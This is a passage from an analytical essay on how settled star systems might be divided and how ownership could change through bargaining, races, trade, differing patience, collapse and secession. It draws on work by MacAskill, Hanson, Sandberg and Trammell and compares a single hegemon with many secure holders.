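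Equal shares for each person would require the organisers to choose a census date and decide who counts as a person. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI, and digital minds are easy to copy. If they count, a group could make a billion copies the week before the census, so the rule would favour groups with more computing power. Giving each group an equal share sounds just as fair, but it would give the late group 3,333 systems instead of 7,000.

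The last row shows what might happen if each group could refuse the deal and race instead. Assume that a race would waste a fifth of the stars' value, so that the groups could expect the equivalent of 4,800, 2,400 and 800 systems from it. A standard model of bargaining gives each party what it could get without a deal, plus an equal part of whatever the deal saves:

xᵢ = dᵢ + (10,000 − Σd)/3

Here xᵢ is what group i receives, dᵢ is what it would get from the race, and Σd is the sum of those amounts. The deal saves 2,000 systems, so each group gains 667. The late group does better than in the race, but it gets only about a fifth of what it would get if every person had an equal share. If the strongest racers have to consent to a principled procedure, its result will therefore stay close to that of a race.

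The timing of the negotiations could matter as much as the principle. If the groups had negotiated before anyone knew who would be ahead, each might have expected a third of the stars from a race, and the same formula would have given each 3,333 stars. MacAskill also warns that a principled procedure can go wrong because the principle chosen is a bad one.

### What a race would waste

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used economic theory to work out how settlers would behave if every empty system went to whoever arrived first. Settlers land at an "oasis", such as a star system, gather resources there for a while, and send out "seeds" to found new colonies. They can choose how long to stay and how fast, how far and how well protected the seeds travel. The number of seeds from one oasis that can be expected to survive the journey is

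G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources gathered, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that have to set out for one to survive.

If G is above one at the front of the expansion, some settlers could leave a little earlier or send their seeds a little faster, lose more of them, and still not die out. They would get ahead of everyone else and found the next colonies. Settlers at the front keep giving up growth for speed until G falls to one and there is no growth left to give up. At that point, a colony that can send a thousand seeds loses 999 of them on the way.

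This result can come about without anyone wanting it, because settlers with other priorities fall behind and the colonies at the front descend from those who cared most about staying there. Hanson finds that such settlers would give up enormous resources for tougher seeds. Under constant risk, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far. Settlers left behind would hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks.

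Hanson's racers strip a star system of whatever supports fast growth and move on, so most of its starlight might remain unused and undefended. This is a problem for MacAskill's argument, which depends on somebody claiming everything worth having and keeping it. Hanson accepts that slower waves of settlers could follow and use what the first left behind. The lasting owners might then be people who arrived second or third, in which case a first-come rule would reward patience more than it seems to.

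Hanson initially left coordination for later work. In a later chapter, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of rapacious and restrained behaviour on the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He did not estimate in either work how much the settlers would save by agreeing not to race. A standard model of contests gives a rough idea of how much they might save. If three equal parties compete for a prize and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, each spends two ninths of the prize's value, so together they spend two thirds of it.

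However, the parties can't use the resources of stars they have not yet reached. If all three start from one solar system and compete for 10,000 others, they can waste at most about 0.01 per cent of the resources at stake before the first ships land. The waste becomes large only if new colonies also race, as Hanson's colonies do at every stop.

This is Hanson's main disagreement with Armstrong and Sandberg. In Hanson's model, colonies expand in short hops over many generations, which gives selection time to act. In Armstrong and Sandberg's, probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so every colony is only a step or two removed from the people who launched the first probes and can still share their aims. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore think there would be no tendency towards waste. They are probably right if long flights are as easy as they calculate, but Hanson's model becomes more likely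 if dust forces settlers to stop often.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, returned to the question by looking for the fastest possible expansion. He assumes that settlers can turn matter entirely into energy. If they use a fraction f of their mass to build probes and the rest to launch them, the top speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

v/c = √(1 − f²)

A group that builds probes out of half its mass can launch them at 87 per cent of the speed of light. If it uses only a tenth, it gets a fifth as many probes, but they travel 15 per cent faster, at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light. Dust and radiation eventually make further speed pointless, and Sandberg concludes that even a very fast expansion would use few resources compared with what it could reach. The exception is a race in which every group has hit the speed limit. The groups might then send huge numbers of extra probes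 to raise their chances of winning.

He still thinks that settlement needs rules, because groups can't coordinate once they are too far apart to communicate. He warns that using resources early could reduce their value by a factor of up to 10³⁰, since computers can do far more with the same energy in a colder universe. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel disputed this in 2019, arguing that a civilisation can already dispose of the disorder its computers create without waiting for the universe to cool. The case for early rules doesn't depend on that figure, because distant settlers can waste resources in war whatever the temperature.

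### When arriving first means launching later

A first-come rule doesn't always favour whoever launches first. A later ship that is fast enough can overtake an earlier one if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where d is the delay in years, L the distance in light-years, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the earlier and later ships as fractions of the speed of light. Over 100 light-years, a ship at 60 per cent of the speed of light can leave 33 years after one at 50 per cent and still arrive before it. Over ten light-years, it can afford a delay of only about three years. The late group in the opening example could thus lose the nearest stars and win the more distant ones, if it spent its extra years on better engines.

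Sandberg finds that when two groups start at the same time with equal technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources takes everything. It sends a probe to each of its rival's targets and uses its extra energy to arrive first. A difference in starting resources could therefore produce a far more unequal allocation than the split of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 systems in the opening example.

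The weaker group has some chance if it uses surprise or a well-chosen stopover. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends its probes straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but if it settles nearby stars first and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. This works only because the stronger group made the mistake of not taking the nearby stars itself.

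Even groups with no interest in owning galaxies may feel they have to claim them. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty, but each fears that another will seize resources and use them against it. Because launching takes few resources, the safest choice for each is to grab everything first. The same reasoning applies to countries on Earth. Under a first-come rule, a government that wanted to wait and think would have to trust all its rivals to wait too.

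### How far ahead one party could be

The examples so far give every group a substantial share of the resources at the start. Advanced AI might change that before anyone leaves the Earth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anybody or breaking international norms. He describes scenarios in which one country ends up with more than 99 per cent of world output.

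The argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as an economy gets larger. AI could cause this if more output paid for more machines, and these did the research that raised output further. Take a simple case in which each side's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, so that

dY/dt = aY²

where Y is output and a is a constant. Let the leader start with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else, trading and sharing technology as one bloc, with 40.

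| Growth of the leader's economy | Growth of everyone else's in the same time | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 60% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |
| 1,000 times | 3 times | 99.8% |

With exponential growth at equal rates, the leader's share would have stayed at 60 per cent. Under the same equation, a leader that starts with less than half loses share, provided the others act as one bloc.

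Trade and the spread of technology could keep the others much closer to the leader, because they would grow partly on its discoveries. Discoveries might spread more slowly than they do today if AI systems did most of the research, since few people would know the secrets and spies would have hardly anyone to recruit. Forethought's post also has a large omission, military intervention. A nuclear-armed country that saw its share falling from 40 per cent towards zero would have the same reason to attack early as the largest group did when its neighbour was outgrowing it.

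Waste heat also limits growth on Earth. If humanity used about sixty times as much energy as it does now, the heat released would equal one per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs and eventually warm it by about 2°C. Output could grow much further if each unit needed less energy, but a leader that wanted a thousand times as much industry would probably have to move some of it into space.

Even if neither side can win on Earth, one could still win by being first to build solar collectors around the Sun. On the schedule for taking Mercury apart, the collecting area doubles about 55 times in 31 years, or once every seven months on average. If two parties follow that schedule and keep building until they have used all the sunlight, the first gets 53 per cent of it with a head start of one month, 77 per cent with one year and 99.8 per cent with five years. The first party could also shade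 its rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun, at least until its own began to overheat.

It is doubtful that anyone would get a five-year head start. Every country with self-copying machines would want to use them at once, on Earth as well as in space, and few would wait a year while a competitor's machines kept doubling. Secrecy would also be difficult, because the project needs whole industries that don't yet exist, and creating them would take an effort far too big to hide. This is true even though thin collectors are hard to see from the side and asteroid mining would be a plausible cover for building them. Beaming power between planets and protecting machines from radiation are also unsolved problems at this scale.

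A small lead would matter more if the machines doubled faster. With a doubling time of one month instead of seven, a one-month head start would give the leader two thirds of the Sun's output. The leader's share depends on the length of the lead divided by the doubling time, and nobody can yet estimate either with much confidence.

Contests that continue beyond the solar system are the least likely to end with one owner. Whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy could launch more and faster probes than anyone else and might shoot down rivals' ships as they left. But Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small group could escape by sending a few very fast probes towards the most distant galaxies. By the time the dominant power learned where the probes had gone, the expansion of the universe might have put them permanently out of reach. To prevent this, it would have to settle those galaxies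 first, even if only to police them.

The three rules would matter less if one party got far ahead on Earth or around the Sun. A country with nearly all the world's industry would win a race and outbid everyone at an auction. Only equal shares for each person would give it much less, and it could refuse that procedure or any other it disliked. MacAskill expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all the others. If he is right, who gains would depend largely on that country's or coalition's values.

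### What the law allows

International law already rules out the simplest way to allocate space, which is to let each country keep whatever it reaches first. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which has more than 110 parties, forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Nothing in the article limits it to the solar system, so it would also forbid a country to claim a planet orbiting another star.

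The treaty is much less clear about material that someone has dug up. In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they obtain from asteroids and elsewhere in space. The act also disclaims American ownership of any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws on space resources. More than fifty countries have accepted that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation by signing the Artemis Accords, a set of principles the United States launched in 2020. A rival treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

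If a miner owns what it removes, it could in theory take Mercury apart without claiming to own Mercury. The Outer Space Treaty also lets people keep ownership of objects they build in space, so the builders would own the finished swarm. Other countries could object that Article I reserves the use of space for the benefit of all countries, or that occupying every good orbit around the Sun amounts to appropriation. No court has decided such a case, so the practical rule for material and sunlight is close to first come, first served.

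Lawyers also disagree about private claims, because Article II mentions only national appropriation. Most think companies can't claim territory either, since Article VI makes governments responsible for what their citizens do in space and requires them to supervise it. Such supervision works while a company has offices on Earth, but it is much harder to apply to settlers who have declared independence, or to an AI system that founds a colony long after its makers have died.

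The treaty also provides no lawful way to allocate a star system. It has no registry of claims, no authority that could hold an auction and no formula for sharing. A country can leave by giving one year's notice, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A government could therefore launch while a member, withdraw during the flight, and have no obligations under the treaty by the time its ship arrived.

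## How holdings could change without conquest

A holder that nobody can conquer can still sell its stars, give them away or break up. In 1991 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and faced no invasion, yet it split into fifteen countries, and the largest kept only about three quarters of the land. A group of star systems could split in the same way at any time over a billion years.

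### Trade, gifts and moving stars

Settlers would probably have to trade just to keep their territory together, because stars drift past one another, at tens of kilometres a second near the Sun. At 30 kilometres a second, a star covers 84 light-years, the radius of the territory in the opening example, in about 840,000 years. Long before a billion years had passed, the three groups' systems would be scattered around the galaxy. A group that wanted its systems close together would have to swap some of them with new neighbours.

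One-for-one swaps change only which star systems a group owns, but other trades also change how many. Suppose the largest group thinks one unusual system is worth ten ordinary ones, while the other groups value it like any other system. The largest group will end up with that system whoever lands there first, but if another group does, that group can ask for several ordinary systems in return. The first allocation then still affects how rich each group is, even though trade stops it from affecting how the unusual system is used.

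Gifts can divide a holding among more owners without reducing its total size, though every share still derives from the first landing. If every owner leaves its systems to two heirs once every thousand years, one founder has 1,024 heirs after ten thousand years, and the late group's 1,000 systems come to less than one per heir.

### Why the most patient owner tends to end up with everything

Differences in saving could shift far more resources than occasional gifts could. At the end of a 1928 paper, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey predicted that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in Mitra and Sorger, *On Ramsey's conjecture*, 2013).

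An owner's discount rate, ρ, is the lowest yearly return that persuades the owner to wait. The owner saves if capital earns more than ρ and spends some of it if capital earns less. If one owner has a ρ of 1 per cent and another has a ρ of 2 per cent, both save while capital is scarce and earns 3 per cent. As capital becomes plentiful, its return falls. Below 2 per cent the second owner starts to sell, but the first keeps buying until the return reaches 1 per cent. By then the first owner has all the capital and the second lives on wages.

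Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that an economy with capital can stay constant only if the most patient household owns all of that capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that the economy reaches this pattern of ownership in finite time from any starting point. Their model has a fixed number of households that live for ever, foresee all future prices, treat those prices as given and cannot borrow. Each household has a constant discount rate, one is more patient than all the rest, and each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before.

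The result depends on households making decisions continuously and being unable to borrow. If they decide at intervals instead, capital can move in cycles or chaotically, and Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Truman Bewley found in 1982 that if households can borrow, everyone but the most patient eventually consumes nothing.

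To apply the idea to stars, suppose that owners live entirely on what their stars produce, and that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. Such an owner consumes a fraction ρ of its wealth every year. If stars bring a return of r, its wealth after t years is

W(t) = W(0) × e^((r − ρ)t)

and the ratio between two owners' wealth changes by a factor of e^((ρ₂ − ρ₁)t), whatever r is. Let the late group discount the future at 0.1 per cent a year and the largest group at 0.2 per cent, and let them trade only with each other.

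| Years after settlement | Late group's systems | Largest group's systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,792 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 5,000 | 6,728 | 272 |
| 10,000 | 6,998 | 2 |

The individual trades are tiny. In the first year, the largest group sells the late group about six sevenths of one system in exchange for 46 per cent of the late group's output. No group has threatened another, and the largest group prefers each sale to keeping the stars, so shares can change even under perfect security.

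Even under lasting defence-dominance, the final distribution may not depend on the first. In Mitra and Sorger's model, the outcome is the same whoever owns the capital at the start. A patient household that begins with nothing can save out of its wages until it owns everything. Groups seeking stars may have no wages to save, in which case a group that started with no stars would never gain any. Patience would then decide which of the groups that did start with stars ended up with the stars.

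Economists used to have a good reason to expect limits on how far wealth would concentrate on Earth. When the rich accumulate machines, workers become relatively scarce, so wages rise and the return on capital falls. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this correction will fail once machines can replace labour. Nearly everything would then eventually belong to the owners who started out richest, saved most, took the right amount of risk and could bind their heirs to do the same.

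The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, gives roughly the right amount of risk for an investor who wants to outgrow everyone else. Suppose the investor can bet repeatedly, at even money, on heads for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Under the Kelly rule, it stakes 20 per cent of its wealth each time. Staking everything would pay more on average, but the investor would lose all its wealth the first time the coin landed tails.

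Trammell's essay builds on the work of the economist Thomas Piketty, who thought that wealth tends to concentrate until a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Lasting defence-dominance would prevent many of these wars, but heirs could still spend their fortunes. Trammell thinks a family that did so in an automated economy could hardly ever recover its wealth.

An owner can also lose holdings by bargaining badly. A reader commenting on Trammell's essay, citing an essay by Millidge, predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero because AI systems will understand new kinds of capital better than people do. MacAskill would presumably reply that owners will have AI advisers too, since he expects good forecasting to make people much less likely to give up influence by mistake. Those advisers would protect owners only if they were loyal to them.

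### When nothing is left to build

Until technology and settlement reach their limits, a saver can get richer by building. After that, it can add to its holdings only by buying from someone else. Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income today, and expects their share to approach 100 per cent near technological maturity, when solar panels and robot factories fill the available space. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital can outgrow labour without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, which he considers an extreme assumption. With a finite supply of stars, that condition would eventually fail.

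Patient groups can still accumulate ownership after building ends, as they do in the table, where the number of stars never changes. But any group can then keep its share for ever by refusing to sell, however patient its neighbours are. During a period of growth, refusing to sell would not have protected its share, because its neighbours could have built more.

Landowning families once used the fee tail, a legal device that stopped heirs from selling the family's land. Trammell notes that most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. A rule against selling stars would be just as vulnerable to repeal by the society that made it.

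Defence-dominance would hinder some transfers. An impatient group could not easily borrow against its stars, because a lender that wanted to repossess them would have to conquer them. Outright sales have a similar problem, since a buyer who beams a century's worth of energy across ten light-years as payment has no way to make the seller leave.

Shares would also stay the same if all owners were equally patient. But for the ratio between two freely trading owners' shares to stay within a factor of two of where it began for a billion years, their discount rates could differ by no more than 7 in 10 billion a year. Ordinary differences in temperament would exceed that limit, though owners who refuse on principle to discount the future at all might stay within it.

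Economists have looked for conditions under which Ramsey's result fails, because real wealth is much less concentrated than it predicts. Hayashi calls it an uneasy implication that, at a fixed return, some households' wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence in the long run while other households' wealth grows without limit. If patience falls as owners get richer, the leader stops buying before it has everything. Owners who enjoy having stars for their own sake may also keep some. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find that less patient people can also hold on to capital if newcomers with no wealth keep joining the economy. This effect is weaker once the stars are full, or if newcomers can't earn a wage.

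### Change behind a fixed border

England's official religion changed twice in the 1550s without a foreign invasion. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, which Elizabeth I outlawed a few years later, after Mary died. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill uses the two queens as evidence that rulers try to make their beliefs permanent, but they are equally good evidence that one ruler's death can undo the attempt.

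Revolt may become harder because, as Trammell points out, a government with a robotic army needs no popular support to suppress an uprising. But such an army also makes a palace coup more valuable, since whoever takes control of it gains the same protection against everyone else.

Secession is different, because a high defence ratio helps the rebels: a central government that wants a region back has to attack it. In the simple model of conquest used earlier, the ratio of nine that protects the late group from both its neighbours together would also let any tenth of its own systems leave. The hundred systems that left would need a ratio of 99 to withstand everyone else. At a ratio of 999, every system in the group could declare independence. A very high defence ratio therefore makes borders between groups safer but makes the groups themselves easier to break up. All this assumes that rebels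 control the defences where they live, so a cautious government would try to keep local defences under central control.

A group could persuade another without sending a fleet. In MacAskill's picture, the first spacecraft to reach a new system build a radio telescope array to receive instructions from home. The same array could pick up a neighbour's messages. If the late group converted the largest group to its own way of life, 7,000 systems would be run according to its values, though it would still hold only 1,000 of them.

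Values can also drift without anyone trying to change them. Settlers who meant to fill their stars with cities might have descendants who preferred wilderness, and after a million years the stars might serve purposes that no founder would recognise, even though the border had not changed. For anyone who cares about how the stars are used, as MacAskill does, this matters more than who owns them.

### How long civilisations last

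Some holders would collapse. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that civilisations seem to have a kind of half-life, meaning that their risk of collapse doesn't increase with age. He infers that they fall through bad luck rather than decadence that builds up over time.

Most of the data are about empires. According to the draft paper *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, Samuel Arbesman showed in 2011 that the lifetimes of 41 empires over three millennia fit an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant risk produces. Sandberg's draft book *Grand Futures* finds the same pattern in other datasets. Arbesman's empires lasted a little over two centuries on average, which implies a risk of about 0.45 per cent a year. On that pattern, a 500-year-old empire has the same 63 per cent chance of surviving another century as a new one. *The mortality of companies* cites similar findings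 for Italian, Spanish and French firms, whose lifespans are close to exponential.

With only forty-one cases, a constant risk is hard to tell from one that rose or fell by about a sixth each time an empire's age doubled. The average can also hide ageing. If fragile empires die early, the old ones in the sample are the sturdiest, which could cancel out a real increase in each empire's risk. In a 2023 study of hundreds of premodern states, Marten Scheffer and colleagues did find that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

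The figure of 0.45 per cent also depends on how an empire's end is defined. Rome fell in 476, or in 1453 if the eastern half counts. And many past empires ended by conquest, the one cause that defence-dominance would remove. The figure is therefore a poor forecast for settled stars, but it gives a starting point for judging how much safer they would have to be.

With a constant yearly risk of h, a holder has even odds of lasting T years if

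h = ln 2/T

| Period with even odds of survival | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion |

The collapse rate of Arbesman's empires is more than six million times too high for a holder to last a billion years. Experience could hardly ever confirm that a holder's rate was low enough. To be 95 per cent confident of it from the record alone, an observer would have to watch for 4.3 billion years without seeing a collapse.

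The risk may not be constant. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰, so the risk of extinction ought to fall as a civilisation grows. This argument is persuasive for extinction, but it may not apply to holdings, because a group can lose its stars without anybody dying out.

Sandberg's remedy for bad luck is to have backup civilisations. If one crashes, the others "pick up the pieces" and resettle that part of space. This is good for civilisation, but it can undo the first allocation by giving territory to new owners. Suppose that each of the 10,000 systems in the opening example collapses once every 220 years on average, and that settlers from another system, chosen at random, then take it over. The groups' shares would drift at random until one group owned everything, which would take about 1.6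 million years. Each group's chance of becoming the sole owner equals its original share, so the late group has one chance in ten. If systems lasted a million years on average, this would take about seven billion years.

A group that always reached its own failed systems before outsiders did would do much better. With 1,000 systems that failed independently, it would practically never lose all of them at once. The main danger is failures with a common cause. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) lists correlated risks among the things that change how long a civilisation can expect to survive. If one millionth of each system's 0.45 per cent risk of failure came from something that struck the whole group at once, such as a flaw in shared software, the group would have only an even chance of lasting about 150 million years.

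### Ways to make an order last

MacAskill and Finnveden et al. think that future technology could greatly reduce these internal risks. Their main proposal is an institution run by AGI. Its founders would write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AGI control of the police and the army. They would store copies of the original AGI in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the institution could reload the original and ask it whether they were still faithful. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

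The copying part is sound. If there are eleven copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year, and the majority repairs the rest every year, the chance that six or more fail in the same year is about 4 in 10 billion. That is low enough for better than even odds of lasting a billion years. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently.

But copying preserves the text without settling what it means in a new situation. The real Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the constitution allowed a national bank, less than four years after both had attended the convention that drafted it. Those who set up the first AGI also have to give it the right goals, because perfect copies would preserve a mistake too. Finnveden and colleagues add that people seem to store their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions. If AGI does the same, it may be hard to rule out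 that new experience will shift its values, and an original kept in storage would have to judge a world it had never seen.

MacAskill extends the idea to treaties. Two countries could bind themselves permanently if each could inspect the other's military AIs and confirm that they would enforce the agreement. An inspection report sent between stars, however, would be years old when it arrived.

Indefinite lifespans would remove succession as a source of change. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would share Stalin's suspicion of colleagues and his wish to be in charge, so they might not stay united for long. A biological ruler who didn't age could still die of other causes. At a risk of death of one in a thousand a year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, the ruler would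 have even odds of living another 690 years or so. Sandberg says in the 80,000 Hours interview that over a long enough life a person turns into somebody else, which he is happy to accept. A dictator who changed that much might abandon the ideology he started with.

Another method is to design the next generation. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, so a dictatorship might need no secret police, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. He also worries that moral progress would be lost, since it may depend on young people who don't share their elders' views. Designing citizens this way also creates a practical problem for a government meant to last a billion years, because citizens who can't disapprove of it can't warn it about its mistakes.

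Self-modification would let people make their own beliefs and desires permanent. Someone might choose to obey a religious teacher and to always want to obey, but the teacher may change, or die and leave two successors who give incompatible instructions. Holders who made a false belief permanent would normally lose ground to competitors who could still learn. If conquest were impossible, those holders could keep that belief for much longer.

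None of these methods has to work for a billion years at the first attempt. The government described earlier, which uses each secure period to secure another twice as long, has reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Starting from ten years, it takes 27 such stages to pass a billion years. If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all 27 is about 6 per cent. An even chance of completing them requires 97.5 per cent at every stage. The order eventually ends if the chance of failure per stage stays fixed, but it has an 81 per cent chance of never ending if the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage. The argument therefore depends on whether each stage makes the next one safer as well as longer.

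MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have managed something like this, since their liberal values have survived for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". Their constitution also protected slavery, which lasted until 1865. Whether the founders' values have persisted therefore depends on how much values can change and still count as the same ones.

### Which claim survives

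The processes above affect the strong claim, that shares never change, and the weak one very differently.

| Process | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade and gifts** | Fails with the first unequal trade | Survives, unless everybody gives to a common fund |
| **Differences in saving** | Fails, unless owners refuse to sell or are equally patient | Fails among owners who sell freely for long enough, except that those who start with nothing may stay there |
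| **Succession, revolt, persuasion and drift** | Survives for ownership | Survives for ownership, but says less and less about how the stars are used |
| **Secession** | Fails for the original groups | Survives, since the new holders descend from the old ones |
| **Collapse** | Fails if outsiders resettle the ruins | Survives as a matter of odds: a larger first share gives a better chance of ending up with everything |

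## What a world without conquest would mean for power

Trade, saving and collapse can all move stars from one holder to another, but if defence is strong enough, nobody can take them by force. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill leaves open whether such a world would be good or bad overall. Much depends on the alternative, and the main one in his essay is a hegemon.

### One ruler or many

A hegemon is stable because it controls all organised force, so only its own soldiers, machines, provinces or rulers can end its rule. A balance among many holders is stable because conquering any one of them would take too many resources. This balance doesn't depend on treaties or goodwill, but it does require k to stay high everywhere.

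| | One hegemon | Many secure holders |
|---|---|---|
| **What keeps it stable** | A monopoly of force | A high defence ratio in every domain |
| **What could end it** | A coup, secession, or a ruler who gives up power | An unforeseen weapon, one holder outgrowing the rest, sales, or a disaster that spreads |
| **Variety of values** | Whatever the ruler permits | Differences between holders, plus whatever each permits at home |
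| **Reach of one bad ruler** | Everyone | That ruler's own share |

MacAskill doubts that a dictator would ban only war and torture and leave everything else to local choice, although a hegemon could in principle allow that much variety. He thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and they never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. A dictatorship would also lose the gains from bargaining between people with different values. If one holder of resources cares most about preventing suffering and its neighbour about preserving wilderness, each can trade something it hardly values for something it values greatly.

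Having many holders doesn't guarantee many ways of life, however. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. If that happened in ten countries before they settled the stars, power would be balanced among ten small groups of owners.

Dividing the stars among many holders also spreads the risk of a bad ruler. Suppose each holder has one chance in ten of using its resources well and one in a hundred of doing something monstrous with them. On average, a tenth of the stars go to good use and a hundredth to monstrous use, whether there is one holder or a hundred. But a single hegemon has a 90 per cent chance of using none of them well. With a hundred equal and independent holders, the chance that none does is about one in 38,000, but the chance that at least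 one does something monstrous rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. Someone who mainly fears losing everything should therefore prefer many holders, while someone who can't accept an atrocity anywhere has some reason to prefer one.

In his later essay for Forethought, MacAskill makes an argument that seems to favour a single decision-maker. Suppose a good future requires success at five challenges, each with an even chance. If different people handle each one, all five succeed only 3 per cent of the time. A single decision-maker who gets everything right or everything wrong has a 50 per cent chance. But MacAskill warns that people who gather power for good ends may misjudge their own wisdom. Secure borders also provide most of the same benefit without a hegemon, because each holder makes all five decisions for its own stars. A hundred such holders would use about half the stars well. The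 exceptions are decisions whose effects cross borders, such as whether to build a machine that could trigger vacuum decay.

### Whether victory or defence comes first

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who wanted the country to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of these weapons. The United States made no such threat, and once the Soviet Union could retaliate, deterrence protected both countries. If the United States had used those four years to disarm everyone else, its later arsenal would have protected an American world order.

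Defence-dominance works in the same way. It preserves whatever distribution of power exists when it arrives, so it protects rivals if it comes before one power has won and the winner if it comes afterwards. Even if it arrives early, it may not be enough to protect rivals from a leader that is still growing. In the earlier example of superexponential growth, the leader starts 1.5 times as strong as everyone else combined. It is 6 times as strong when its economy has grown tenfold, 51 times after hundredfold growth and about 500 times after thousandfold growth. A defence ratio of 20 would protect the others after tenfold growth but not after hundredfold growth. A ratio of 1,000 would protect them throughout, if they built their defences in time.

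If people know that conquest is about to become impossible, they have reason to seize territory while they still can. In Korea, truce talks began in July 1951 and lasted two years, while the armies kept fighting over hills near the front. Chinese forces launched a last offensive in July 1953, within two weeks of the armistice. The line has hardly moved since, so the side that took ground in those final days has held it for more than seventy years.

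The weaker side may also panic. One danger of advanced AI listed in *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* is that a state facing permanent dominance by a rival might decide it is safest to cripple the rival's AI projects.

### What such a world would prevent

In August 1990 Iraq, with about eight times as many people as Kuwait, overran it in two days. If military strength were proportional to population, a defence ratio above eight would have kept the Iraqi army out. Small countries now depend for this kind of safety on powerful allies, which may be busy elsewhere or want something in return.

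Wiblin expects a defence-dominant universe to become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. He contrasts this with the fictional universe in which every civilisation lives in terror of the others. Without wars to fight, owners could also spend less on arms. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, or 2.5 per cent of world output. But the cost of living in scattered habitats for safety might offset the saving. If it came to a tenth of owners' output, it would be four times the share spent on armed forces today.

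Secure borders would also leave room for different ways of life. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and gave subjects who disagreed the right to sell their property and leave. The settlement mostly kept the peace for six decades, but it excluded Calvinists, and the wars that followed its collapse in 1618 killed perhaps a fifth of the empire's people. Princes could still attack one another, so the peace depended on them continuing to accept it. Defence-dominance would remove that weakness, but it would not give people the right to leave, which mattered most to subjects who did not share their prince's faith.

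### What nobody could stop or put right

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is also an argument against a world without conquest. A coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991, nearly seven months later. If defence had gained a decisive advantage during those months, Iraq could have kept Kuwait for good.

People can sometimes overturn an unjust distribution from within. Apartheid in South Africa ended through negotiation, without a foreign invasion, and Nelson Mandela became president in 1994. But the white government needed black workers, who could strike. A government with robot workers and a robot army would have much less reason to negotiate.

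Cambodia is a harder case for defenders of secure borders. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a quarter of the population. The killing ended when Vietnam invaded and took the capital within two weeks. Vietnam acted largely because Khmer Rouge troops had been raiding its villages. In a fully defence-dominant world, both the raids and the invasion would have failed, and the killing could have continued until the regime collapsed or chose to stop.

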